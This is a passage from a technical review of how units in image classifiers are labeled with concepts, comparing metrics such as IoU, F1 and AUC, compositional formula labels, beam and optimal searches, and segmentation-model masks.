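Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal" because every active image shows an animal, and precision is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat" because the unit activates on every dog and every cat. Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for all the other labels.

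Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as a prediction of whether the unit will activate. The 2014 study of the scene network treats the unit as a detector of the concept, which swaps the names "recall" and "precision". What that study called a unit's precision is recall in the table above.

### Missing labels and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turn the example into two tests for any metric. Each test starts with a label known to fit the unit and makes the label worse.

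The missing-labels test changes a random half of the ones in the concept vector to zeros. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "dog" for the pet unit. The extra-labels test changes random zeros to ones until the number of ones has doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad. A good metric should give a lower score in both tests. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 percent of the units in every test. The tests covered units in vision and language models and simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

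The table gives results for the real units. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen active input ranks higher on the concept than a randomly chosen inactive one. Inverse AUC swaps the roles of the unit and the concept. Mean activation difference compares the unit's average activation on inputs with and without the concept.

| Metric | Units whose score fell with labels missing | Units whose score fell with extra labels | Passes |
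| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | no |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | no |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | no |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | yes |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | yes |

Of the 18 metrics, only the last five in the table pass. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. F1 ranks labels in the same order as IoU because it equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

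Most of the failures occur when a concept is rare. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 1,000 images, out of a million, that show its concept. If another 1,000 images are given the same label, the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and the label agree, falls only from 1 to 0.999, because nearly all the images still have neither the label nor an active unit.

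Balanced accuracy, the measure behind the 85.6 percent for VGG-16's airplane unit, can have a similar problem. If half of the airplane pictures lost their labels at random, the success rate on the pictures still labeled would stay about the same, and the rate on everything else would hardly change as long as airplanes were rare. The score is good evidence that the unit responds to airplanes, but it can't show that "airplane" is broad enough.

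Real labeling mistakes are not random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with related concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. To add extra labels, for example, they replaced a category with the smallest broader category containing it. The same five metrics did well.

IoU also falls with both extra and missing labels at the low scores typical of network dissection. Adding labels at random raises IoU only if the score is below b/d, where b is the share of pixels on which the unit is active without the concept and d is the share with neither. When the unit mask covers 0.5 percent of the pixels, b/d is at most about 0.005, well below the cut-off. For a concept that covers 2 percent of the pixels, a score of 0.04 would fall to about 0.024 if random additions doubled the number of labels, and to about 0.033 if half the labels were removed at random.

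The tests give less support to the human ratings, which are a form of recall, because recall never fell in the extra-labels test. Raters would approve "animal" for a dog unit as readily as "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues know of no human study that used a metric that passes both tests. One reason is the cost of also collecting judgments on images that don't activate the unit, most of which don't show the concept.

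A reliable metric must pass both tests, but passing them is not enough. Cosine similarity passes both, yet it barely distinguished right labels from wrong ones after Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of units. The change did not affect the other metrics.

They also compared the metrics on units with known concepts, such as those in a classifier's output layer, by checking whether right labels scored higher than wrong ones. Correlation did best, with an average of 0.88 out of 1, while IoU scored 0.81 and precision 0.80. They suggest that IoU loses information by reducing activations to zeros and ones, which removes differences among weaker activations. They caution that hidden units may behave differently from output units.

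### Testing labels on generated images

Outlined images are expensive, and they exist only for concepts that someone decided to annotate. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test labels without them. They give the label to a text-to-image model, which produces a set of pictures, usually 50. They run these through the network together with a control set of ordinary photographs, and average the unit's activation map to get one number per picture. They then compute two scores:

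AUC = share of all (control, generated) pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more

MAD = (mean activation on generated pictures − mean activation on controls) / standard deviation on controls

An AUC of 0.5 means the unit responds no more to the generated pictures than to the controls. In that case, the mean activation difference (MAD) is around 0.

Kopf and colleagues first checked CoSy on output units, whose correct labels are known. Across four classifiers, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random ones between 0.44 and 0.49. This is an easy check, because a random category usually has nothing to do with the correct one. It doesn't show whether CoSy scores the correct label above one that is slightly too narrow or too broad.

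Kopf and colleagues then scored three later labeling methods on hidden units in six networks. CLIP-Dissect, which matches units with words using a model trained on pictures and captions, had average AUCs from 0.78 to 0.95. INVERT, which picks the dataset label with the highest AUC, ranged from 0.73 to 0.96. The comparison favours INVERT, as they acknowledge, because it chooses labels that do well on the same measure. MILAN, which writes free descriptions, ranged from 0.44 to 0.65. Some of its descriptions, such as "white areas", are hard to turn into pictures, so the low scores may be partly due to the image generator.

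In the 2025 tests, both of CoSy's scores, MAD and AUC (which Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse AUC), fail the missing-labels test. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 control photographs show pets, and that someone labels the pet unit "dog". Generated images of dogs would activate the unit more than the other 990 photographs do, so "dog" would get an AUC of at least 0.99, and the more accurate label "pet" could score at most 0.01 higher.

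Oikarinen and colleagues explain why such metrics still suit generated pictures. Only the generated pictures are labeled with the concept, although some of the controls may show it too. A metric that penalized missing labels would lower the score of a unit's correct label just because those controls were unlabeled. They suggest measuring precision on generated pictures and recall on existing images, then combining the two into F1. Another option is to have a model label all the images, including the controls.

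Averaging the activation map also discards where the unit responded. A unit that responds to grass could score well for "horse" if the generator usually puts horses in fields, whereas an outline of the horse would exclude most of the grass. But network dissection depends on annotated outlines. If nobody has annotated "pet", it will label the pet unit "dog", with an IoU of 0.67 on the six images, even though the label "dog OR cat" would score 1.

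## Logical formulas as labels for units

Mu and Andreas allow labels that combine several concepts, such as "dog OR cat". They define a concept as a function that takes a pixel and gives 1 if the pixel shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Every concept is a formula, and applying AND, OR or NOT to formulas gives another formula. The operators work pixel by pixel, so "dog OR cat" gives 1 for every pixel that shows a dog or a cat.

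Each formula therefore has a mask, which a researcher can compare with the unit mask just like the mask of a single concept. The label of unit k is the formula L with the highest score:

label(k) = argmax_L IoU(k, L)

Network dissection is the special case in which L contains only one concept. The unit mask is the same in both methods.

### Searching for a formula

There are too many formulas to score them all. With 1,105 concepts, and with OR, AND and AND NOT as the ways to attach each new one, a researcher could write about 12 billion formulas of three different concepts, although many of them would be equivalent. Mu and Andreas use beam search, which keeps only a few candidates at each step:

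1. Score every single concept and keep the 10 best.
2. Attach every concept to each of these 10 in each possible way, which gives about 33,000 candidates, and keep the 10 with the highest IoU.
3. Repeat until the formulas reach a maximum length, and return the best one.

The length of a formula is the number of concepts in it. The search discards most candidates early, so it can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) reports that this happened for 9 percent of the explanations of a ResNet.

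Mu and Andreas illustrate the search with unit 483 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, which responds to water.

| Formula | IoU |
| --- | --- |
| NOT blue | 0.004 |
| blue | 0.006 |
| river | 0.08 |
| water | 0.14 |
| water OR river | 0.15 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.16 |

"NOT blue" covers most of the dataset and is almost useless as a label on its own. It enters the formula because the search tries excluding each concept in turn from the candidate formulas it has kept. Most of the final score comes from "water", and the other two concepts together add only 0.02. That gain is uncertain, because another figure in the same paper gives the full formula an IoU of 0.13, lower than the score of "water" here.

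### When an extra concept raises the score

Suppose a formula has an IoU of s and a researcher adds "OR pitch". The formula now covers some extra pixels, of which g lie in the unit mask and h lie outside it. The intersection grows by g. The union grows only by h, because it already contained the whole unit mask. The score rises if

(I + g) / (U + h) > I / U, that is, if g / h > s

where I and U are the old intersection and union. Put differently, more than s/(1 + s) of the extra pixels must lie in the unit mask. At an IoU of 0.05, this is slightly less than 5 percent.

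The inequality reverses for exclusions. Adding "AND NOT railing" raises the score if less than s/(1 + s) of the pixels it removes lie in the unit mask.

Unit 106 shows both kinds of addition. Its best single concept is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. With three concepts, the label is "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court", with an IoU of 0.12. With ten, the label also includes batter's boxes, baseball stadiums, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, and excludes football fields and railings, which raises the IoU to 0.17. Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields in general, except football fields.

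The first part of this conclusion is convincing. Anyone who saw only the label "bullring" would badly misjudge the unit, and adding other fields to the formula more than triples the score. The exception for football fields is much less certain. At an IoU of about 0.16, excluding them raises the score as long as the unit mask covers less than 14 percent of the pixels removed. The mask covers only 0.5 percent of all pixels, so the formula could exclude football fields even if the unit were active on them at more than 25 times its average rate. The exclusion may mean only that the unit responds less to football fields than to other fields.

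### Results on a scene network

Across all 512 units in the layer, the average IoU of the best label rose 68 percent, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Allowing more than ten concepts raised it little further.

An average of 0.099 still leaves much of the units' behavior unexplained. The formula overlaps 18 percent of the unit mask if the two cover the same number of pixels, and 45 percent if the formula covers 2 percent of the dataset. Mu and Andreas suggest that the unexplained behavior may come from noise, mistakes by the units, or concepts missing from Broden.

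They also read the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 88 units (69 percent) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 were polysemantic. They divided the meaningful units into three kinds. The examples below use three-concept formulas, with the IoU in brackets.

| Kind of unit | Units | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One abstraction, related words | 50 | skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower (0.06); sink OR bathtub OR toilet (0.16) |
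| One abstraction, unrelated words | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape (0.12); ball pit OR orchard OR bounce game (0.12) |
| Specialization: one thing without another | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue (0.13); attic AND NOT floor AND NOT bed (0.15) |
| Polysemantic | 40 | bakery OR bank vault OR shopfront (0.08); operating room OR castle OR bathroom (0.05) |

Some specializations may arise only because Broden's scene labels cover the whole picture. Removing the floor and bed from the area labeled "attic" leaves mainly the walls and ceiling. A unit that responds to sloping ceilings could get this formula even if beds have no particular effect on its response.

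Units also shared labels less often when the formulas were longer. With one concept, only 42 percent of the labels belonged to a single unit, and 15 units shared the label "pool table". With three concepts, 97 percent of the labels were unique, and with ten all of them were. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that the units are much more specialized than their single-concept labels suggest.

Some units with different labels clearly do differ. Two units have the label "pool table OR arcade machine OR slot machine", and another two have "pool table OR golf course OR fairway". The one-word label "pool table" would not distinguish the two pairs. But with billions of possible formulas, even units that behave almost identically would usually get different ones. Three units share the label "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two others share "sink OR toilet OR countertop", although all five may respond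 to much the same bathroom fixtures. The rise from 42 to 97 percent therefore reflects both real differences between units and the greater variety of available labels.

### Labels and the network's accuracy

Mu and Andreas next tested whether the network predicts more accurately when units with better-fitting labels are active. For each unit, they measured the network's accuracy on the inputs where the unit's activation exceeds its threshold. This accuracy correlated with the IoU of the unit's ten-concept label at r = 0.31. In a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60, so a high IoU does not always indicate good performance.

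The correlation for images accounts for about a tenth of the variation between units, and it doesn't show that well-labeled units cause correct answers. Bathrooms, for instance, contain distinctive objects that annotators have outlined. Units that respond to those objects would get a high IoU, and the same objects might also make bathrooms easy for the network to recognize.

### Changing predictions by copy and paste

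Formulas can also suggest ways to fool the network. Mu and Andreas studied the last layer before the output, so every unit has a weight for every scene category. They looked up the units with the largest weights for a category, picked one whose formula contained an odd concept, and edited a picture to match.

One of the units that contributed most to "fire escape" had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", so the researchers pasted a cradle into a street. A unit for "clean room" also responded to ice, so they put an igloo in a corridor. For "viaduct", they used a unit that responded to washing machines. Unit 483, which contributed to "swimming hole", responded to water that wasn't blue, so they made the water blue to weaken its response.

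They tried each edited picture on the ResNet-18 and on three other networks trained on Places365. All four networks had classified the original pictures as "street", "corridor", "forest path" and "swimming hole".

| Edited picture | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-161 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Street with cradle | fire escape | street | cradle | fire escape |
| Corridor with igloo | clean room | alcove | igloo | corridor |
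| Forest path with washing machines | viaduct | viaduct | viaduct | laundromat |
| Swimming hole with blue water | grotto | grotto | grotto | hot spring |

The edits worked on the ResNet-18 every time. On the other networks, the three pasted objects produced the intended category in only three of nine attempts. Some of the other predictions, such as "igloo" and "laundromat", are reasonable descriptions of the edited images. Mu and Andreas attribute the igloo result to a quirk of the ResNet-18 and the more consistent result for blue water to a bias in the training data. The second explanation seems plausible because all four networks stopped predicting "swimming hole".

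Putting washing machines in a forest surprisingly makes a network answer "viaduct". Someone who knew only that the unit responds to viaducts would have had no reason to try this, so the formula had some predictive value. But Mu and Andreas chose the examples by hand and don't report how many edits failed. In an appendix, they varied the size and position of the pasted objects. Very small objects usually left the prediction unchanged. The igloo example was quite reliable, and the cradle example was less so. A reviewer of their paper complained of "tantalizing examples, but no large-scale measurements".

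A larger test would need a control, such as pasting in an object of the same size that isn't in the formula. AlexNet classified the corridor with the igloo as "alcove", which shows that a pasted object can change a prediction without moving it towards the intended category. The edits also change the activations of many units at once, so they can't show that the chosen unit was responsible. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as causal proof.

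### Longer formulas always score at least as high

The main quantitative evidence for compositional explanations is the rise in average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099, but a rise was nearly certain in advance. A formula allowed up to ten concepts can still use only one, so the best attainable IoU can't fall as the maximum length grows. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, object that the method uses the same score to choose a formula and to judge it. In their tests on four networks, formulas of three concepts had a higher IoU than single concepts for at least 99.8 percent of units. Mu and Andreas report a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the increase, but this does little to answer the objection because it rules out only the possibility that nothing changed.

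The size of the increase in IoU can still be informative. IoU falls when a label is too broad, as the tests in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* confirm, so adding concepts indiscriminately doesn't raise it. Some units also have formulas with fewer than ten concepts. The formula for unit 30 has only six, presumably because the search found no other concept that raised IoU.

To judge the increase, one would have to know how much IoU would rise by chance. A researcher could estimate this by pairing each unit's mask with the annotations of a different image and running the same search. The shuffled masks would keep their sizes and shapes but lose any connection with the concepts, so any gain in IoU as formulas grew from one concept to ten would be due to chance. Another option is to choose each formula on half of the images and score it on the other half. Mu and Andreas do neither, and their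 published scores come from the same images they used to choose the formulas.

A rough calculation suggests that chance overlap could raise a formula's score, but probably only slightly. The ADE collection has 22,210 images, so a unit mask of 0.5 percent has the area of about 111 whole images. Suppose the formula so far has the same area and an IoU of 0.05, and the search tries adding a scene label that applies to only five images. If the unit mask happens to cover a quarter of one of them and none of the other four, adding the label raises the score only from 0.0500 to 0.0501. To raise it to 0.059, the mask would have to cover 40 percent of the five images' combined area, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

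Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the rise in unit 106's IoU from 0.05 to 0.17, but a much better one for the rise in unit 0's, from 0.106 with three concepts to 0.107 with ten. Unit 0 responds to bars and counters, and its seven added concepts include "NOT bottle" and "NOT drawer". The search also picks the highest-scoring of about 33,000 candidates at each step, so lucky additions are more common than in a formula chosen in advance. It is not known how much of the average increase is due to luck.

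Another check is to compare how often a unit activates on images that fit its label and on images that don't. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) does this for labels from a different method. About 89 percent of crosswalk images activated the unit labeled "crosswalk", compared with 28 percent of other images. For a unit labeled "dishcloth, paper towel", the figures were 18 percent of matching images and 37 percent of others, so that label is probably wrong.

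### A measure that favours short labels

Makinwa and colleagues propose judging labels by detection accuracy instead. This is the share of the images showing the labeled thing in which the unit mask overlaps it at all:

detection accuracy = images where the unit mask touches the label's mask / images that contain the label

They compared single concepts with formulas of three concepts in the final layers of four networks.

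| Network | Units whose formula had the higher IoU | Units whose formula had the higher detection accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 43% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 61% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.95% | 45% |
| DenseNet-161 | 99.95% | 43% |

Average detection accuracy generally fell as formulas grew to ten concepts. Makinwa and colleagues conclude that longer formulas score higher on this measure only when the higher score is justified. However, the measure has a bias of its own, against OR formulas. When no image shows both concepts, an OR can never score higher than the better of its two parts, even if the unit responds to both. For example, suppose a unit responds to 80 of 100 images with bullrings and 60 of 100 images with tennis courts, and no image shows both. "Bullring" scores 0.8, "tennis court" scores 0.6, and "bullring OR tennis court" scores 140/200, or 0.7.

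Detection accuracy also ignores everything else that activates the unit, so it doesn't penalize a label for being too narrow. When Makinwa and colleagues used the measure to choose among the search's candidates, about 86 percent of the ResNet-18's units got a single concept as their label. They found that these labels were more weakly related to the network's accuracy, and they recommend the measure more for evaluating labels than for choosing them.

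La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, also warn that longer formulas can inflate IoU, and they recommend reporting several measures together. Two of these are the share of the label's pixels that lie in the unit mask, d, and the share of the unit mask that lies on the label, a. Together they determine the IoU:

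1 / IoU = 1/d + 1/a − 1

An IoU of 0.10 can mean that the label covers half of the unit mask while only 11 percent of the label's pixels activate the unit, or the reverse. Adding an OR never lowers the share of the unit mask that the label covers, and adding an exclusion never raises it. Reporting both shares would show whether a formula improved by covering more of the unit mask or by removing pixels that don't activate the unit.

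### One abstraction or a list

Even a reliable gain in IoU doesn't show that the concepts in a formula have anything in common. Mu and Andreas's appendix lists the labels of the first 40 units, without selecting the best ones. Four of these labels show how hard the formulas can be to interpret.

| Unit and authors' reading | One concept | Three concepts | Ten concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7: fields of plants | vineyard (0.057) | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field (0.127) | 0.133 |
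| 16: gyms, windmills and other things | ice rink (0.031) | ice rink OR basketball court OR martial arts gym (0.064) | 0.112 |
| 32: red things | red (0.045) | fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring (0.058) | 0.069 |
| 36: complex white structures | boat (0.041) | boat OR ship OR aircraft carrier (0.062) | 0.082 |

Adding clearly related concepts raises unit 7's IoU a lot, but the IoU of unit 16, which Mu and Andreas consider polysemantic, more than triples. With three concepts, unit 16 looks like a detector of indoor sports halls, and only the longer formula adds windmills and fire escapes. Unit 36 similarly seems to respond to ships until the longer formula adds lighthouses, roller coasters and water towers. The number of units that count as polysemantic therefore depends partly on formula length.

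Because the search maximizes IoU, it can replace the right general label with a list of examples. For unit 32, the best single label is "red", but the search replaced it with a list of three red places, which has a higher IoU. "Red" covers many pixels that don't activate the unit, and the list covers far fewer of them.

Mu and Andreas read the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as a description of vertical rails, which Broden doesn't annotate. Someone looking at the images that activate the unit most can see what the three concepts have in common, but the formula doesn't contain that idea. "Bakery OR bank vault OR shopfront" has the same form, yet they class that unit as polysemantic. The division into 28 units with a hidden abstraction and 40 polysemantic ones therefore depends on human judgment, and the paper reports no check of whether other people would agree. Later methods that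 try to split polysemantic units into single-meaning parts must also decide what counts as one meaning.

The two readings lead to different predictions. If unit 102 responds to vertical rails, it should be active on barred gates and banisters, which aren't in its formula, and inactive on parts of buses that have no rails. If it responds to three unrelated things, there is no reason to expect either. Pasting a cradle into a street scene can't distinguish the two readings, because a cradle is in the formula and also has rails. A barred gate would have been a better test, because it has rails but isn't in the formula.

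Another way to settle the matter is to annotate vertical rails and see whether that one concept matches the unit better than the list does. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a method for probing units with arbitrary concepts, which would make this test much less work. The result for "red" is a reason for some caution, however. If a unit responds only to certain kinds of rail, a list of places where those rails occur could have a higher IoU than "vertical rails", even though the rails activate the unit.

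Makinwa and colleagues offer some evidence that many long formulas restate a simple label in more words. When they let the search continue only while detection accuracy improved, 245 of the ResNet-18's 512 units ended up with a single concept as their label. They inspected these units and judged that for 179 of them, the single concept expressed the same abstraction as the longer formula. This too is a judgment by the people who proposed the method.

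### Concepts that no single formula can find

Mu and Andreas acknowledge that labeling individual units is "fundamentally limited" because it can't detect concepts distributed over several units. Their method uses OR and AND to combine concepts within one unit's label, but it never combines units. If ten units each respond weakly to dogs and only their sum identifies dogs reliably, the search could label all ten with formulas that don't include "dog". Mu and Andreas therefore warn against assuming that a network doesn't encode a concept just because no unit has it as a label.

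They still see two advantages in studying single units. If a concept matches one unit, that is evidence that the network has separated the concept from others. Studying single units also avoids a dispute about methods that train an additional model to read concepts from a whole layer, since a sufficiently complex model might learn the concept on its own instead of finding it in the network.

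## How a formula depends on the search, the concept list and the activation range

Mu and Andreas label each unit with the best formula their beam search finds for the top 0.5 percent of the unit's activations. The search builds these formulas from a list of annotated concepts. A different search, concept list or activation range can produce a different formula for the same unit.

### When beam search misses the best formula

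Beam search can miss the best formula even with only six pixels and three concepts. The masks below come from *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, in which Biagio La Rosa and Leilani Gilpin describe a search that always finds the best formula. Each digit is a pixel, and 1 means the pixel belongs to the mask.

| | Mask | IoU with the unit mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | 111000 | |
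| c1 | 110011 | 2/5 |
| c2 | 110100 | 2/4 |
| c3 | 101011 | 2/5 |

Suppose the search keeps only one candidate at each step. It starts with c2, which has the highest IoU. The best extension is "c2 AND c1", which covers the first two pixels and has an IoU of 2/3. Adding c3 with OR lowers the IoU to 3/5, and adding it with AND or AND NOT lowers it to 1/3, so the search returns "c2 AND c1".

The best formula with three concepts is "(c3 AND NOT c1) OR c2", with an IoU of 3/4. Its first part covers only the third pixel, the only pixel of the unit mask that c2 misses. But "c3 AND NOT c1" has an IoU of 1/3 on its own, and three other pairs of concepts score higher, so even a search that kept three candidates at each step would discard it.

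Scoring all the billions of possible formulas would avoid the problem, but it would take decades for a single unit. This estimate assumes about 0.11 seconds per formula, the speed of ordinary beam search in La Rosa and Gilpin's tests.

### A search that is guaranteed to find the best formula

La Rosa and Gilpin avoid most of this work by estimating scores from pixel counts. They separate the pixels that have exactly one annotation from those that have several, and write the IoU as

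IoU = (I₁ + I₂) / (N + E₁ + E₂)

where N is the size of the unit mask, I counts the formula's pixels inside the unit mask, and E counts its pixels outside. The subscript 1 stands for pixels with one annotation and 2 for pixels with several. In the six-pixel example, c3 is the only annotation on the third pixel but shares the first, fifth and sixth with other concepts. Its counts are I₁ = 1, I₂ = 1, E₁ = 0 and E₂ = 2, which gives 2/(3 + 2), or 2/5, as before.

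The split helps because two concepts can't share a pixel that has only one annotation. For these pixels, OR adds the counts of the two sides, AND gives zero, and AND NOT keeps the left side's count. The search can therefore compute I₁ and E₁ exactly without processing the masks again.

For pixels with several annotations, the counts give only a range for how much two concepts overlap. If the unit mask contains 100 such pixels, of which A covers 60 and B covers 50, then "A OR B" covers between 60 and 100 of them and "A AND B" covers between 10 and 50. The search uses these ranges to calculate the lowest and highest IoU that a formula could have. It also calculates an upper bound on the IoU of any longer formula built from that one, by assuming that each further concept adds as much of the unit mask as the most helpful concepts in the list do.

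The search then works on the formula with the highest upper bound, extending it or computing its exact score. If one formula is certain to lead to an IoU of at least 0.08 and another can't lead to more than 0.07, the search drops the second and its extensions. Since an upper bound is never lower than the exact score, this pruning can't remove the best formula.

On Broden, the search estimated the IoU of about 128 million formulas for each unit of a ResNet-18 but computed it exactly for only 47 on average. It took 96 minutes per unit, slightly less than an ordinary beam search that kept five candidates. Beam search guided by the same kind of estimates took two minutes, but without the guarantee.

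La Rosa and Gilpin compared the formulas from beam search with the best ones for three networks trained on scenes, with up to three concepts in each formula. The IoU columns below cover only units where the two searches returned different formulas.

| Network | Units with a different formula | Share of those with equal IoU | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, best formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
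| ResNet-18 | 9% | 17% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 2% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 27% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The paper calls all of these beam-search formulas non-optimal, but some have the same IoU as the formula from the new search and differ only in how they connect the concepts. Excluding these ties lowers the share of DenseNet units with non-optimal formulas from 39 percent to about 28 percent.

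The gains in IoU are also very small. In the ResNet, a tenth of the units gain an average of 0.004, which hardly changes the average for the layer. By comparison, that average rose by 0.04 when Mu and Andreas lengthened the formulas from one concept to ten. Beam search is therefore good enough for comparing the average scores of networks.

It is less reliable for the wording of a single label. When the searches disagreed, the two formulas usually contained different concepts. In other cases only the grouping changed, as when "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, became "(white AND table) OR sink", with 0.040. The new formula includes sinks of any colour, not just white ones. A difference of 0.004 is weak evidence about whether colour affects the unit's activation.

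### Exclusions that no image tests

A formula can also imply something about a unit that the probing dataset can't test. Beam search labeled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit responds to ball pits except in dining rooms. Broden has pictures of flowers in dining rooms but none of ball pits in dining rooms, so the exclusion is based only on flowers.

The optimal search instead returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". This formula applies the exclusion only where there are images to support it, and La Rosa and Gilpin present it as the correct one. However, the two formulas differ only on pixels that show both a ball pit and a dining room. No such pixels exist, so the formulas have the same mask and the same IoU. A guarantee of the highest IoU is therefore no reason to prefer either formula, and a search could return either. To catch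 such cases, a researcher would have to check which combinations of concepts in a formula occur in the images.

The guarantee is also limited to formulas that add one concept at a time, use each concept once and stay within the chosen length. The search slows down when no formula fits a unit well, because too many candidates have similar scores. Like beam search, it can only choose from the concepts in the list.

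### Masks from a segmentation model

To add a concept to Broden, someone would have to outline it in thousands of images. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, also by La Rosa and Gilpin, replaces the annotators with a segmentation model, a network that assigns a category to every pixel. An "open-vocabulary" model accepts new categories as words, so a researcher can write a list of concepts, run the model on any set of images, and use the resulting masks to search for formulas.

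The model gives each pixel one concept from the list, so the masks for concepts in the same list never overlap. To get overlapping masks, the researcher supplies several lists, such as objects, parts and colours, and the model labels every pixel once for each list.

La Rosa and Gilpin tested the method on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, using ADE images in which people had already outlined the concepts. They gave the model that generates masks the annotators' list of concepts, so that only the masks differed. For the units' strongest activations, the formulas had an average IoU of 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with the human ones. The standard deviation across units was 0.044 in both cases, much larger than the 0.009 difference between the averages.

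Each formula's score depends on the masks used to find it, so the two averages measure agreement with different masks. The higher average therefore doesn't show that the model outlines objects more accurately than people do. If the model tended to merge small objects into larger patches, for example, a unit's coarse activation map might fit those patches better than precise outlines. Scoring both sets of formulas against the human masks would be a fairer test of whether the model can replace annotators.

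The formulas differed more than their scores. For the strongest activations, the two methods' formulas shared only 56 percent of their concepts. Some disagreements hardly matter, such as "CD player" in one formula and "video player" in the other. In others the model was wrong. For example, it often labeled vertical tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin also found units that seemed to respond to a visual pattern that the concept list had no word for, so each method gave a different object that shows the pattern.

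One hundred people rated the formulas on a scale from 1 to 5. Both methods received an average rating of 3.53 for how many of a formula's concepts appeared in the active regions. The formulas from the model's masks scored slightly higher on relevance to the task, at 3.34 compared with 3.13. Like the earlier human ratings of labels, these ratings covered only regions where the unit was active.

### A bird classifier and a pool table

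The method is most useful when nobody has outlined the right concepts in images by hand. La Rosa and Gilpin compared two ways of probing a ResNet-50 trained to identify bird species. One used ADE's images of rooms and streets with human-drawn masks, and the other used bird photographs with a concept list that included species, colours, shapes and body parts.

With ADE, one formula contained "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, and another contained "car" with 0.22. La Rosa and Gilpin describe these concepts as hallucinations of the bird network. The overlap may be real, since a unit can respond consistently to pool tables even if there were none in its training data. But the label does little to explain how the network tells birds apart, even though 0.328 is an exceptionally high score in this literature. With the bird photographs, the average IoU for the strongest activations was 0.077, compared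 with 0.052 on ADE, and raters gave the formulas 4.30 for relevance, compared with 1.51.

Using a model to draw the masks introduces new errors, several of which depend on how the researcher writes the concept list. The model must assign every pixel a concept from the list, so it mislabels any object that the list leaves out. Adding "background" or "other" provides a label for these objects, but this works well only if the model learned such a category in training. If the list contains both "cat" and "animal", the model must choose one for each cat, so the mask for "animal" may leave out cats.

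Adding a concept can also change the masks of concepts already in the list. La Rosa and Gilpin argue that a badly chosen addition does no harm, because the search will ignore a concept that doesn't fit the unit. The search can ignore the new concept's own mask, but the addition may still remove pixels from other concepts' masks. They saw only minor effects in their experiments, mostly in the concepts that formulas exclude.

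These models are particularly weak at recognizing patterns and other abstract concepts. Many of them learned from fixed phrases such as "a photo of a", which suit objects better than textures or arrangements. This limits how well the method can test Mu and Andreas's interpretation of one unit as responding to vertical rails. If a model's mask for "vertical rails" had a low IoU, the interpretation might be wrong, or the model might be bad at finding rails.

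*LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose labels and a text-to-image model to generate pictures of them. It gives the label "hen" to one unit that two other methods labeled "chicken". The narrower label is better only if the unit responds less to roosters than to hens. The method can miss concepts that the image generator can't draw, and abstract concepts are again difficult.

### One formula for each range of activations

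La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco's Clustered Compositional Explanations cover a unit's weaker activations as well as its strongest ones. The method collects all of a unit's nonzero activations on the probing dataset and sorts them into five groups with K-means, which puts each value in the group with the closest average. The lowest and highest values in each group set the limits of an activation range. The unit mask for a range contains only the pixels whose activations fall inside it, and the search finds a separate formula of up to three concepts for each mask.

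Ordinary beam search took more than an hour for one search, so running five per unit would be slow. La Rosa and colleagues shortened each search to less than two minutes by using the sizes and positions of the concept masks to estimate which formulas could score well. They chose five ranges because dividing the activations further mostly produced the same labels again.

The open-vocabulary study used the same five ranges. Its results for the ResNet-18 show how the formulas change from the weakest activations to the strongest.

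| Range | IoU, human masks | Share of the unit mask on the label | Share of the label in the unit mask | IoU, model's masks | Concepts in common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (weakest) | 0.219 | 35% | 37% | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 32% | 18% | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 28% | 15% | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 23% | 14% | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.070 | 18% | 14% | 0.079 | 56% |

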